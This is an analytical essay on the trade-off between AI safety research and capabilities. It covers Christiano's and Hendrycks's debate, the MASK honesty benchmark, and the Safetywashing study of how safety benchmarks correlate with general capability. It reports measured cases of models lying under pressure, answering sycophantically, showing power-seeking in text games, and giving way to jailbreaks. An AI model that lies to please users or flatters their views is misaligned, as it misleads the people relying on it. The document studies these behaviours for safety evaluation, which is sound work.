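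Suppose a strict rule prevented all of this acceleration but also made safety research less productive. On Christiano's numbers, if the extra time were useful only for more safety research, the rule would do more harm than good once it cut productivity by more than 1%. If each day were worth ten times as much for other reasons, perhaps because governments were using the time well, the rule could cut productivity by up to about 10% before it did more harm than good.

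Hendrycks believed that some alignment teams were speeding up progress substantially, citing OpenAI's work on human feedback, which he thought helped ChatGPT arrive early. Another commenter thought that some of the most valuable ideas in AI came from people concerned with safety, so the number of such people would understate their effect. Christiano answered that most of these ideas had been irrelevant to progress. He thought that people who cared about safety had sped up progress almost entirely by scaling up models on purpose, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

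In a later footnote to his post on human feedback, he made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. That's a lot for one person if a tenth of the whole field adds less than 1%. The two guesses don't strictly conflict, because the field was smaller then and his work included early language model training. But a few unusually influential researchers could account for most of the acceleration, in which case an average across the field would be a poor guide to any one researcher's effect.

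Christiano called the 1% figure a rough argument from first principles and said people should look at the facts of each case. The figure is also nearly four years old. Evidence that techniques from safety teams produced large gains in leading models would raise the estimate, and so would a shift towards AI-run research, if early gains then fed into later ones. Evidence that compute determines the pace of progress regardless of researchers' ideas would lower it. None of this would settle the value of X, which Christiano's formula leaves unspecified.

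## What counts as a general capability

Using these formulas requires deciding what belongs in C, and Christiano and Hendrycks disagreed about that too. Christiano complained that people in AI safety seemed to use "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. He found that definition very fuzzy and thought the case against capabilities externalities was especially weak under it.

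Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes general prediction, classification, reasoning, planning, research, optimisation, data compression, efficiency, following clear instructions, helpfulness, open-ended goals and access to the internet. He described these as extremely general abilities that help with almost any purpose and make a system more intelligent. Specialised abilities such as climate modelling don't count.

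The list mixes abilities, such as reasoning, with internet access, which a developer switches on. It also includes helpfulness and following instructions, which are close to what customers pay for, so Christiano's complaint still partly applies to it.

### Four meanings of the word

People use "capability" for at least four different things. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot and its developer makes four changes:

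- General ability: a new round of training makes the chatbot better at reasoning about everything from mortgages to organic chemistry.
- Hazardous ability: the chatbot gets better at finding software flaws that a thief could exploit.
- Usefulness to customers: the bank connects the chatbot to its account records, so it can tell people why a payment failed.
- Readiness for deployment: engineers block a trick that made the chatbot reveal other people's balances, and the bank's lawyers let it go live.

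Hendrycks and Mazeika limit general capability to performance on typical tasks, because a theorem shows that no method can be best at every task mathematicians could define. For image recognition, Hendrycks uses ImageNet accuracy as the main measure because it predicts performance on many other tasks.

The line between safety research and general capabilities research therefore depends on experimental results. Hendrycks said that if work on adversarial robustness turned out to be the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should work on something else.

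Hazardous abilities need separate treatment. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that drug-discovery methods have already advanced chemical weapons. A narrow drug-discovery model could get much better at designing poisons without improving at anything else, so C would hardly change. A funder should record this as a loss of safety by lowering S.

Usefulness and readiness are harder to classify because they can speed up AI indirectly, by bringing in money. Hendrycks said he doesn't equate general capabilities with commercial value. But part of his complaint about ChatGPT was that it made Google compete harder and sent many billions of dollars into efforts to build general AI. Test scores wouldn't have measured that effect. If a funder measures C as how much sooner dangerous AI arrives, extra investment counts too, however the product attracted it.

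### Splitting truthfulness into parts

Some goals mix safety with general ability, and researchers can try to separate the two. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If it knows the capital is Canberra but says Sydney to please the user, its belief is accurate but it is being dishonest. A model is badly calibrated if it claims to be 99% sure of answers it gets right only 70% of the time.

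Hendrycks counts accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals. He argues that a model trained to seek the truth as far as possible would be a general research tool, which people would probably use for capabilities research.

The separation also depends on the choice of metric. In a survey of safety research areas that he co-wrote, Hendrycks warns against using the Brier score as the main measure of calibration. This score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. A lower score is better.

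Suppose a weak model is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% right, while a strong model is 90% confident and gets 90% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, where lower is better. If the strong model were 99% confident and still got 90% right, it would be overconfident, yet its score of about 0.098 would be much better than the weak model's. A team could therefore report better "calibration" just by training a more knowledgeable model.

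Hendrycks prefers metrics based on the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. In the example, the gap is zero for the two calibrated models and nine percentage points for the overconfident one. Many calibration methods adjust a finished model's confidence without changing its accuracy, so they pass his test easily.

Christiano objected that work on honesty has large externalities, because confident false statements are a major obstacle to selling AI products. Reducing those statements may make models more useful, but it isn't clearly work on honesty, because a model that confidently gets something wrong is usually mistaken or overconfident, not lying.

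Hendrycks's survey identifies a more direct externality. A lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't show, which developers could then use to get more advanced work from the model.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Hendrycks and Mazeika later helped test whether honesty can be separated from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that developers often present tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty. They call this a form of safetywashing, which means presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

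One approach defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Applying this definition to a model requires knowing what the model believes, so the approach treats its consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test usually works like this:

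1. The researchers give the model a prompt with a reason to lie. It might have to write a press statement for someone who would prefer a different figure.
2. They ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each answer asserts.
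4. A program compares the results. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model lied. If the belief differs from the truth, the model was inaccurate.

The honesty score is the percentage of examples in which the model did not lie. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86.4% of them. After removing the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied. Its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

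Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how often they lied. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.1%, but Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples and Llama in 28%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score tended to fall (−0.60).

The fall is less certain than it looks, because a small model often has no stable belief about a fact, and under these rules it then can't be counted as lying about it. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of the examples, the lowest share of any model tested, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9%. In the remaining 73% it was evasive or had no belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest in 47.6% but got a lower honesty score because it lied in 26.6%.

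When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation between honesty and compute weakened. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as a failure. In a forum post introducing *The MASK Benchmark*, the team said it was confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not confident that honesty gets worse.

Later models have done much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the best honesty scores are around 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95%, compared with 57% for GPT-4.5 Preview. But Scale Labs also counts responses in a model's favour when the model is evasive or has no clear belief, and these make up about 25% to 35% of responses. A model that scores 95% might therefore be openly honest only 60% to 70% of the time.

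Researchers can also make a model more honest without training a more capable one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes changing the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it runs. The model's MASK score rose from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, with the largest gains on facts that it had already learned or that were in the prompt. This is fairly good evidence that honesty, at least as MASK measures it, can improve independently of general ability.

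Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether labels like MASK's identify real deception. They use a MASK example to argue that a model may be following an instruction to play a deceptive character, without intending to mislead anyone. They also found that some prompts seem to change what a model believes, in which case contradicting its earlier answer would be honest. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious fiction and prompts that supply new evidence, but they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't separately check whether the model had it.

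The role-play problem matters for the line between safety and capability because a model that follows instructions more closely may lie more often when a system prompt pushes it towards a false story. Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes following clear instructions, so larger models could be less honest partly because they follow instructions better.

MASK also measures only whether a model will lie, not how well it can deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the imposter in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but were about average as imposters. Because it has only one data point per model, the paper doesn't claim that either measure predicts the other. Skill at deceiving is one of the hazardous abilities, and a developer could reduce a model's willingness to lie without reducing that skill.

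### Robustness and user preferences

Christiano's other main example was robustness. Unreliable behaviour keeps AI out of many products, so he argued that any research that makes real systems more robust will also make them more valuable. Hendrycks agreed, but didn't think this made robustness research count as capabilities research. Suppose stickers on a stop sign cause a self-driving car to misread it. A regulator might not allow the car on the road until the fault is fixed, but fixing it doesn't help the car reason or plan.

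However, robustness training can affect general ability. According to Hendrycks's survey, training language models on automatically generated attacks doesn't improve general ability much, but training them on difficult examples written by people does seem to. Two teams with the same safety goal could therefore have very different values of C, depending on where they get their examples.

Training a model on users' preferences predictably improves its general capabilities as a side effect. People comparing two summaries tend to choose the one that captures the main point, so training on thousands of such choices rewards the model for better comprehension. Hendrycks recommends teaching models about more lasting values instead, such as wellbeing, impartiality and keeping promises. He expects this to avoid most of these capability gains because the subject is narrower. He also thinks these values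 would remain relevant in a drastically changed world, whereas preferences about films or summaries might not.

The difference is real but may be hard to maintain in practice. To judge an action by its consequences, a model has to predict them, and a better predictor is a more capable system. Hendrycks advises using whatever predictive ability models already have rather than improving it for the sake of ethics.

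In his survey, he also proposes building AI that is superhuman at moral philosophy but not at research in general. He admits that poorly directed work on this could have large externalities. That seems likely, since it's hard to see how a model could learn to write original philosophy without getting better at reasoning about other things.

### Where alignment and competence overlap

Under some definitions of alignment, no experiment could separate it from capability. People often define an aligned system as one that does what its user or programmer intends. The programmer of a chess program intends it to win, so by this definition a program that wins more games is both better aligned and better at chess. Faster chips would also count as alignment progress. Developers used far more computing power to train GPT-4 than GPT-3, and GPT-4's answers are closer to what users want.

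The reverse happens if "capability" means anything that makes AI more useful. People want systems that do what they intend, so all successful alignment research counts as capabilities research. A funder who combined the two broad definitions would count the same improvement in both S and C and learn almost nothing from comparing them.

A narrower definition of alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. Under this definition, a weak chess program that always tries to win is fully aligned, and faster chips make it stronger but not more aligned. A program that could beat anyone but deliberately loses to flatter its opponent is misaligned.

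This definition fits the criterion much better, but capability defined this way is harder to measure. If a model gives a wrong answer, an observer can't immediately tell whether it couldn't produce the right one or withheld it. MASK is an attempt to distinguish the two for factual statements. For more complicated work, such as research or running a business, there may be no neutral question that reveals how well the model could have done.

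### Can safety work do harm by making AI easier to deploy?

Research that adds nothing to a system's general capabilities might still increase risk by making the system ready for release. It can do this by fixing the faults that kept the system off the market, or by leading managers to believe the system is safer than it is.

Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. It considers its own losses but ignores most of the harm to everyone else, so it accepts more risk than the public should. The chance is 5%, so the company doesn't release the system. A safety team then reduces the chance to 0.9%, and the company releases it. The system is more than five times safer, but the public now faces a 0.9% risk that it didn't face before. If the team had only made the risk look like 0.9%, the public would face a 5% risk.

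The example assumes that the company would otherwise have waited and that nobody else would have released anything similar. Even then, the research still does some good after the release if each improvement makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. But if a system is either safe or not, and researchers are far from making it safe, their work may do little except bring the release forward.

Hendrycks accepts that companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe, but he replies that this effect is very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. He also argues that the same objection would apply to any discussion of existential risk, which draws attention to AI and might attract investment. He doesn't think this is a good reason to give up on safety or keep the subject secret. He adds that safety engineers in other industries don't respond to the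 danger of false reassurance by stopping useful safety work.

This is a good answer to someone who would reject a project for any effect on deployment, however small. But Hendrycks doesn't estimate its size, and in the example above the effect outweighs everything else.

His reply is also less convincing against a more selective version of the objection. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 essay by Wei Dai, calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't allow deployment until it was solved. Other problems are "illegible" because they are obscure or people have a blind spot about them. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so Dai thinks such work has low or even negative expected value. He thinks making an illegible problem legible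 is almost as good as solving it.

This argument implies that a research area can go from helpful to harmful as it succeeds. Once leaders understand a problem, researchers who care about existential risk should consider moving to one that leaders still overlook. The argument counts against some safety work but not all of it, so Hendrycks can't dismiss it by saying that it proves too much.

One commenter was suspicious of any argument that a plain improvement is bad because of how other people will respond to it. Dai asked whether the case against capabilities research had the same form. The commenter thought it was different because capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous. Dai replied that even a more capable model does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it, and that defenders of capabilities research also say a good thing is simply good.

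Dai also gives a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve legible problems first because aligning today's models could teach them what they need to align much more capable ones. Dai would ask how strong that dependency is, and whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

The argument depends on leaders holding back a system when they know it has a serious problem. If competition would make them release it anyway, solving the problem makes the system safer without bringing the release forward. Dai's objection is therefore strongest for cautious companies.

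## How far safety benchmarks track general capabilities

To judge whether a project improves on the default trajectory, a funder needs to know how much of a safety score comes with general capabilities anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika had shown that better image classifiers tend to be better anomaly detectors. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of this kind for language models, covering more than 20 benchmarks used as evidence of safety. They concluded that about half of these benchmarks largely tracked general capabilities.

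Their results cover models from mid-2024. The main analysis used 26 chat models that anyone could download, ranging in size from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Falcon 180B. Most closed models were left out for technical reasons. When the team added OpenAI's GPT-4o to a reduced version of the comparison, it was clearly ahead of all the others, and current models are far ahead of GPT-4o. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study, the team warned that the correlations might change as models improve. For instance, scores on one truthfulness test had seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models.

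### From test scores to a capabilities score

The method has five steps:

1. Run every model on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medical exam questions, common sense and similar subjects. This gives a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column, so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the average score on a benchmark is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, a model that scores 75 gets 1.5.
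3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals as spread out as possible. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or bigger weights would always win.)
4. Use each model's weighted total as its capabilities score.
5. Rank the models by capabilities score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

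The third step compresses 12 numbers into one, which makes sense only if the 12 mostly rise and fall together. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models and 78.3% of the variation between 27 base models, which have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. If the 12 numbers were unrelated, it would capture roughly a twelfth.

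The 70.8% mostly restates the average correlation between the capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%. If every pair of 12 benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component would capture (1 + 11*r*) ÷ 12 of the variation, or 70.2% when *r* is 0.675. So the component is a good summary of how models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, but it doesn't explain why. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that developers who work on every skill at once would produce much the same pattern.

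More recent data support the basic premise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component captured 79.4% of the variation among 96 configurations of frontier models.

The capabilities scores have no natural unit, but with equal weights, a model one standard deviation above average on all 12 benchmarks would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score, at 4.85, so it was typically about 1.4 standard deviations above average. Qwen-1.5 0.5B had the lowest, at −7.56. The scores are relative to the group, so adding several stronger models would lower the other models' scores.

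### Comparing two rankings

For the last step, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety benchmark, the differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is that sum. Here it is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which the study would report as 80%. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

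The team reversed some scales so that a higher safety score always meant a safer model. A positive capabilities correlation therefore means that more capable models tended to get higher safety scores.

This correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If safety scores rose from 98.0 to 98.9 in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but the difference would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at the slope, meaning how much the safety score rises as capability rises. A benchmark is most useful for safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high.

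They repeated the comparison with training compute in place of the capabilities score. Compute is a helpful check because it doesn't depend on the choice of capability tests. They had compute estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. They usually calculated these as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from), so a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would have taken about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The two measures agreed closely, with a correlation of 96.5% among base models.

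As reference points for a high correlation, the team used the 67.5% average correlation between capability benchmarks and the 81.5% correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. They treated anything below 40% as low. With 26 models, a correlation of up to about 39% could also fairly easily arise by chance.

### Results by area

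These are the main results for chat models:

| Area | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | MT-Bench | Answers that a language model rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| | Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
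| | QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| | MACHIAVELLI | Behaving less harmfully in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| | Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
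| | Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Older robustness tests | ANLI | Correct answers to questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| | AdvGLUE | Correct answers despite altered text | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Jailbreak resistance | HarmBench with three attack sets | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

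MT-Bench correlates with the capabilities score about as strongly as the capability benchmarks do, so a company could raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment, as these benchmarks measure it, is hardly a separate research goal. Someone who defines alignment by what a system is trying to do could reply that neither MT-Bench nor Chatbot Arena measures that. Ren and colleagues partly anticipate this reply, arguing that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

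Scalable oversight has a similar problem. Researchers in this area look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. GPQA's questions are meant to be hard enough for realistic experiments of this kind, such as testing whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. But a model's own score on the questions only measures how much science it can do. Ren and colleagues include GPQA among the benchmarks used to calculate the capabilities score in the version of their study published in the NeurIPS proceedings, so the same test could evidently count as either a safety benchmark or a capability benchmark.

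TruthfulQA's correlation with general capabilities depends heavily on the scoring. In one version, models write their own answers and another model judges them. The correlation is 32.8% when answers are judged only on truthfulness, and 72.9% when they must also be informative. A model that always says "I have no comment" never states a falsehood, so it does well under the first rule. It does badly under the second, which requires enough knowledge to give answers that are both true and useful.

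The two versions of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlate very differently with general capabilities. A typical item tells a short story about two job applicants from different ethnic groups, then asks which of them is lazy. In the ambiguous version, the story gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other version, the story supplies the answer, so the question mostly tests reading. The capabilities correlation is −37.3% for the ambiguous version and 76.8% for the other one. BBQ includes the second version for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

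Robustness benchmarks are similarly split. AdvGLUE alters questions from GLUE, an ordinary language test, to cause models to make mistakes. Its capabilities correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the corresponding parts of GLUE, so the alterations didn't separate robustness from general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse, didn't improve with capability. Results for image classifiers were also split, with correlations of 97.9% for ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, and −41.8% for PGD, an attack benchmark.

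So the name of a research area is a poor guide to what its benchmarks measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a later study of 56 benchmarks, also found that safety benchmarks with the same label agree with one another less than capability benchmarks do.

### Negative correlations

Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of hazardous knowledge are not prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't improve the score by making a model more capable. That's correct, but the scores still have a strong negative correlation with general capability. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test that counts the model with the fewest correct answers as the safest, the correlation is −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. A developer could get an excellent score by releasing a useless model, so anyone who claims progress on WMDP also needs to show that the model has kept its other abilities.

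When the correlation is near zero, a model's capability gives little indication of how it will score, unlike when the correlation is clearly negative. The 40% threshold puts both cases in the "low" group, although the written conclusions separate them.

Later training can also change the correlation. Among base models, the capabilities correlations for the three jailbreak tests ranged from −61.5% to −79.2%, much more negative than the −28.4% to −42.8% for chat models. This is probably partly because a weak base model can't produce a competent harmful answer even when it complies. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation went from −19.6% among base models to 40.4% among chat models. The training that turned base models into chat models had at least removed the tendency for more capable models to be less safe on that test.

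The correlations also depend on the kind of capability measured. Ren and colleagues recalculated the capabilities score using only knowledge tests, and then only mathematics tests. AdvGLUE correlated 70.8% with knowledge but 37.0% with mathematics, which would put it in the low group. For hazardous biology, the figures were −95.0% and −68.9%. General capability is a reasonable summary of these models, but a funder who cared mainly about reasoning would get somewhat different answers from one who cared about knowledge.

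### Knowing what is right and doing it

The results for machine ethics suggest a distinction between what models know and what they tend to do. ETHICS asks models to recognise moral considerations in everyday situations, such as whether an excuse for breaking a promise is reasonable. More capable models did this better. The sycophancy test measures a tendency. For example, a user might mention their political views before asking a political question, and the test records whether the model gives the answer the user would like to hear. More capable models did so more often. A company that reported only its ETHICS score would therefore show what its model knows about ethics, but not how it tends to behave.

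A similar pattern appears in tests of instruction following, which Hendrycks counts as a general capability. More capable models tended to do better on IFEval, where a typical instruction sets a word limit, and the capabilities correlation was 57.8%. On RuLES, the correlation was 41.6% for basic rules but only 16.1% when the user tried to talk the model out of following them, so more capable models were not noticeably better at resisting that pressure.

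Ren and colleagues offer the distinction between knowledge and tendencies only tentatively, and there are exceptions. The part of ETHICS about duties tests knowledge, but its correlation with general capabilities is just 38.8%. The MACHIAVELLI results also give little support either way. The longer version of the study reports correlations of about −46% to −53% for MACHIAVELLI's measures of power-seeking and harm, meaning that more capable models behave worse. The conference version reports 46% to 55% and concludes that power-seeking decreases with scale. The sizes are so similar that one version probably has the sign reversed. The scores also differed little between models. The sycophancy result is firmer, since it has the same sign in both versions and is nearly as strong in base models (−65.6%).

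### Why the Brier score rewards accuracy

Calibration is the clearest case in the study because the result can be explained mathematically. Hendrycks had already warned that the Brier score can improve simply because a model answers more questions correctly. To calculate the alternative, root mean square calibration error, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, square the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, average the squares and take the square root. Lower is better for both measures.

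A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer and gets 95% right is overconfident, but its Brier score is much better (lower is better), at 0.95 × 0² + 0.05 × 1² = 0.05.

The Brier score is the sum of the square of the calibration error and a term called refinement. Refinement is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers at each level of confidence.

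| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 60% | 95% |
| Stated confidence | 60% | 100% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.05 |
| Calibration error squared | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Refinement | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Completely fixing the second model's overconfidence would lower its Brier score by 0.0025. Replacing the first model with the second lowers the score by 0.19, or 76 times as much.

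Refinement also improves if a model gives lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong, which is useful in addition to accuracy. If the first model were 90% sure of half its answers and 30% sure of the rest, and was right that often in each group, it would still get 60% right overall, but its refinement would improve from 0.24 to 0.15.

Across the chat models, calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when measured by the Brier score, but a 20.1% correlation when measured by the calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. (The conference version cites a plot of Brier scores as evidence that calibration gets slightly worse with capability, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.) The calibration error's correlation was higher on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, at 47.9%, which is above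 the study's threshold for a low correlation.

The Brier score still works well for comparing methods that adjust one model's confidence without changing its answers. According to Ren and colleagues, one such method, temperature tuning, reduced the average calibration error from 39% to 18% and helped weak and strong models roughly equally.

### The case against relying on intuition

Ren and colleagues wanted to change how researchers choose what to work on, as well as what they measure. For most areas, they gave plausible arguments on both sides before reporting the correlations. On robustness, one side might argue that resistance to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent, so resistance to attacks shouldn't make a model more intelligent either. The other might reply that a model which copes with altered inputs must have learned something more general, or that a superintelligence wouldn't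 fall for simple tricks. The first argument fits the results for jailbreaks and the second fits the results for ANLI, but a researcher couldn't have predicted this from either argument.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* calls "alignment theory" counterproductive as a guide to research on deep learning. By this term it means long chains of abstract argument about how neural networks will behave. The paper doesn't object to broader speculation about risks, and it credits early theorists with the useful idea of corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

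The evidence is enough to show that researchers should measure the correlation, but it's a weak test of intuition in general. Ren and colleagues chose the arguments themselves and didn't ask anyone to predict the correlations in advance. They also skipped the arguments about hazardous knowledge because they thought the correlation would obviously be negative, and they were right. A careful reader of the Brier score's formula would likewise have expected a strong link with accuracy. People seem able to make decent predictions when they look closely at what earns points on a particular test, but predictions about a whole field, such as "robustness" or "ethics", are much less reliable.

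### What the study recommends

The study makes three main recommendations. The creators of a new safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. They should also try to design benchmarks with a low correlation, for example by testing honesty or calibration separately from accuracy. Developers shouldn't claim to have made a model safer unless they have made differential progress.

Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model constant when comparing safety methods would last once a benchmark became popular. Early work on whether image classifiers can handle blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work drifted away from them. A metric that controls for capability by design, as the calibration error does, doesn't depend on researchers following such a norm.

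Ren and colleagues draw their advice on choosing research problems from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which make good use of growing computing power eventually overtake cleverer methods that don't. They would leave safety properties that reliably improve with scale to capabilities researchers, and have safety researchers work on the problems that will remain in larger models. Scaling doesn't necessarily make AI safer overall, since the same models that avoid more misconceptions also contain more knowledge about weapons.

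The conference version also recommends that new safety methods increase the capabilities correlation. The idea is to find techniques that let scale solve problems it isn't solving now. Suppose three models of increasing ability all refuse 50% of harmful requests, and after a new kind of training they refuse 60%, 75% and 90%. The correlation is now 100%, and future models may be safer by default. According to the study, training on human feedback did something like this for toxic language. But the correlation would also be 100% if the new training had left the models refusing 20%, 35% and 50%, so a higher correlation is an improvement only if the safety scores also rise.

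A safety benchmark can be useful even if it correlates highly with general capabilities. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores from diagnostic benchmarks, which measure whether models have reached a dangerous level of ability. A government that wants to know when models could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, needs a test that tracks capability closely.

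Ren and colleagues advise developers to recheck the correlations whenever training methods change. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a later audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, illustrates why. The correlation between capability and the audit's measure of misalignment weakened from −0.45 across 21 models to −0.16 after 19 more were added.

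## What a correlation across models can and cannot show

A funder who applies the criterion wants to know whether one piece of research made models safer than they would otherwise have become. A capabilities correlation can't show this directly, because it describes a benchmark and a particular set of models.

A correlation across models doesn't detect progress that reaches every model equally. Suppose five models refuse 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 of 100 harmful requests, with the more capable models always refusing more, and a new kind of training adds 20 refusals to each. The models are much safer, but their order hasn't changed, so the correlation is 100% both before and after. A correlation can also miss a decline. In a study by Ren and colleagues, chat models had calibration errors 11.5% higher on average than base models, but the correlation between calibration and accuracy was much the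 same.

The correlation indicates how suspicious to be of a higher score. If a benchmark has a correlation of 80% and a company announces that its new, larger model does better on it, the extra size probably explains the improvement. But if a team raises the score of an existing model without improving its mathematics, coding or anything else, the 80% isn't evidence against the team's method. A low correlation doesn't show that a project left capabilities unchanged either, since the method that raised the score might also have made the model better at planning.

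Correlations are not available for some areas of research. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks, though Hendrycks had named all three as good places to find projects with few side effects.

### Testing a technique on a fixed model

A closer test of the criterion is to apply the technique to one model and measure both safety and capability before and after:

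1. Record the model's scores on a safety benchmark and on several general ones.
2. Make two copies. Train one with the technique, and give the other the same amount of ordinary training.
3. Run all the tests again on both copies and compare them.

The second copy gets ordinary training because extra training of any kind may raise scores. Suppose the original model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and scores 70 on the general tests. The copy given ordinary training refuses 62 and scores 72, and the copy trained with the technique refuses 75 and scores 73. Compared with ordinary training, the technique has added 13 refusals and one point on the general tests.

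The comparison across models is still useful here because it helps estimate the default. If each general point usually comes with half a refusal, 12.5 of the 13 refusals are differential progress.

The experiment described earlier that steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty also held the model fixed. Ren and colleagues say this is common practice in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fear it wouldn't last as a general norm, but a reviewer of a single paper or grant can still ask for a comparison that holds the model fixed.

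A technique may behave differently on a larger model, so a careful team would repeat the experiment at several model sizes. The test also can't show what other people will later do with the technique, which was the problem with adversarial training.

### Larger models may also get more safety training

Companies that can afford to train the largest models can usually afford larger safety teams too. If their models do better on a safety benchmark, the cause might be capability, safety training or both.

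Comparing base models with chat models partly tests whether safety training explains the correlation, because developers do much of their safety work after the base model is trained. Ren and colleagues found capabilities correlations of 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA among base models, compared with 78.7% and 81.2% among chat models. Safety training is therefore unlikely to explain most of the link on those two benchmarks. It is a much better explanation for the results on refusing to help with cyberattacks, where the correlation was negative among base models and positive among chat models.

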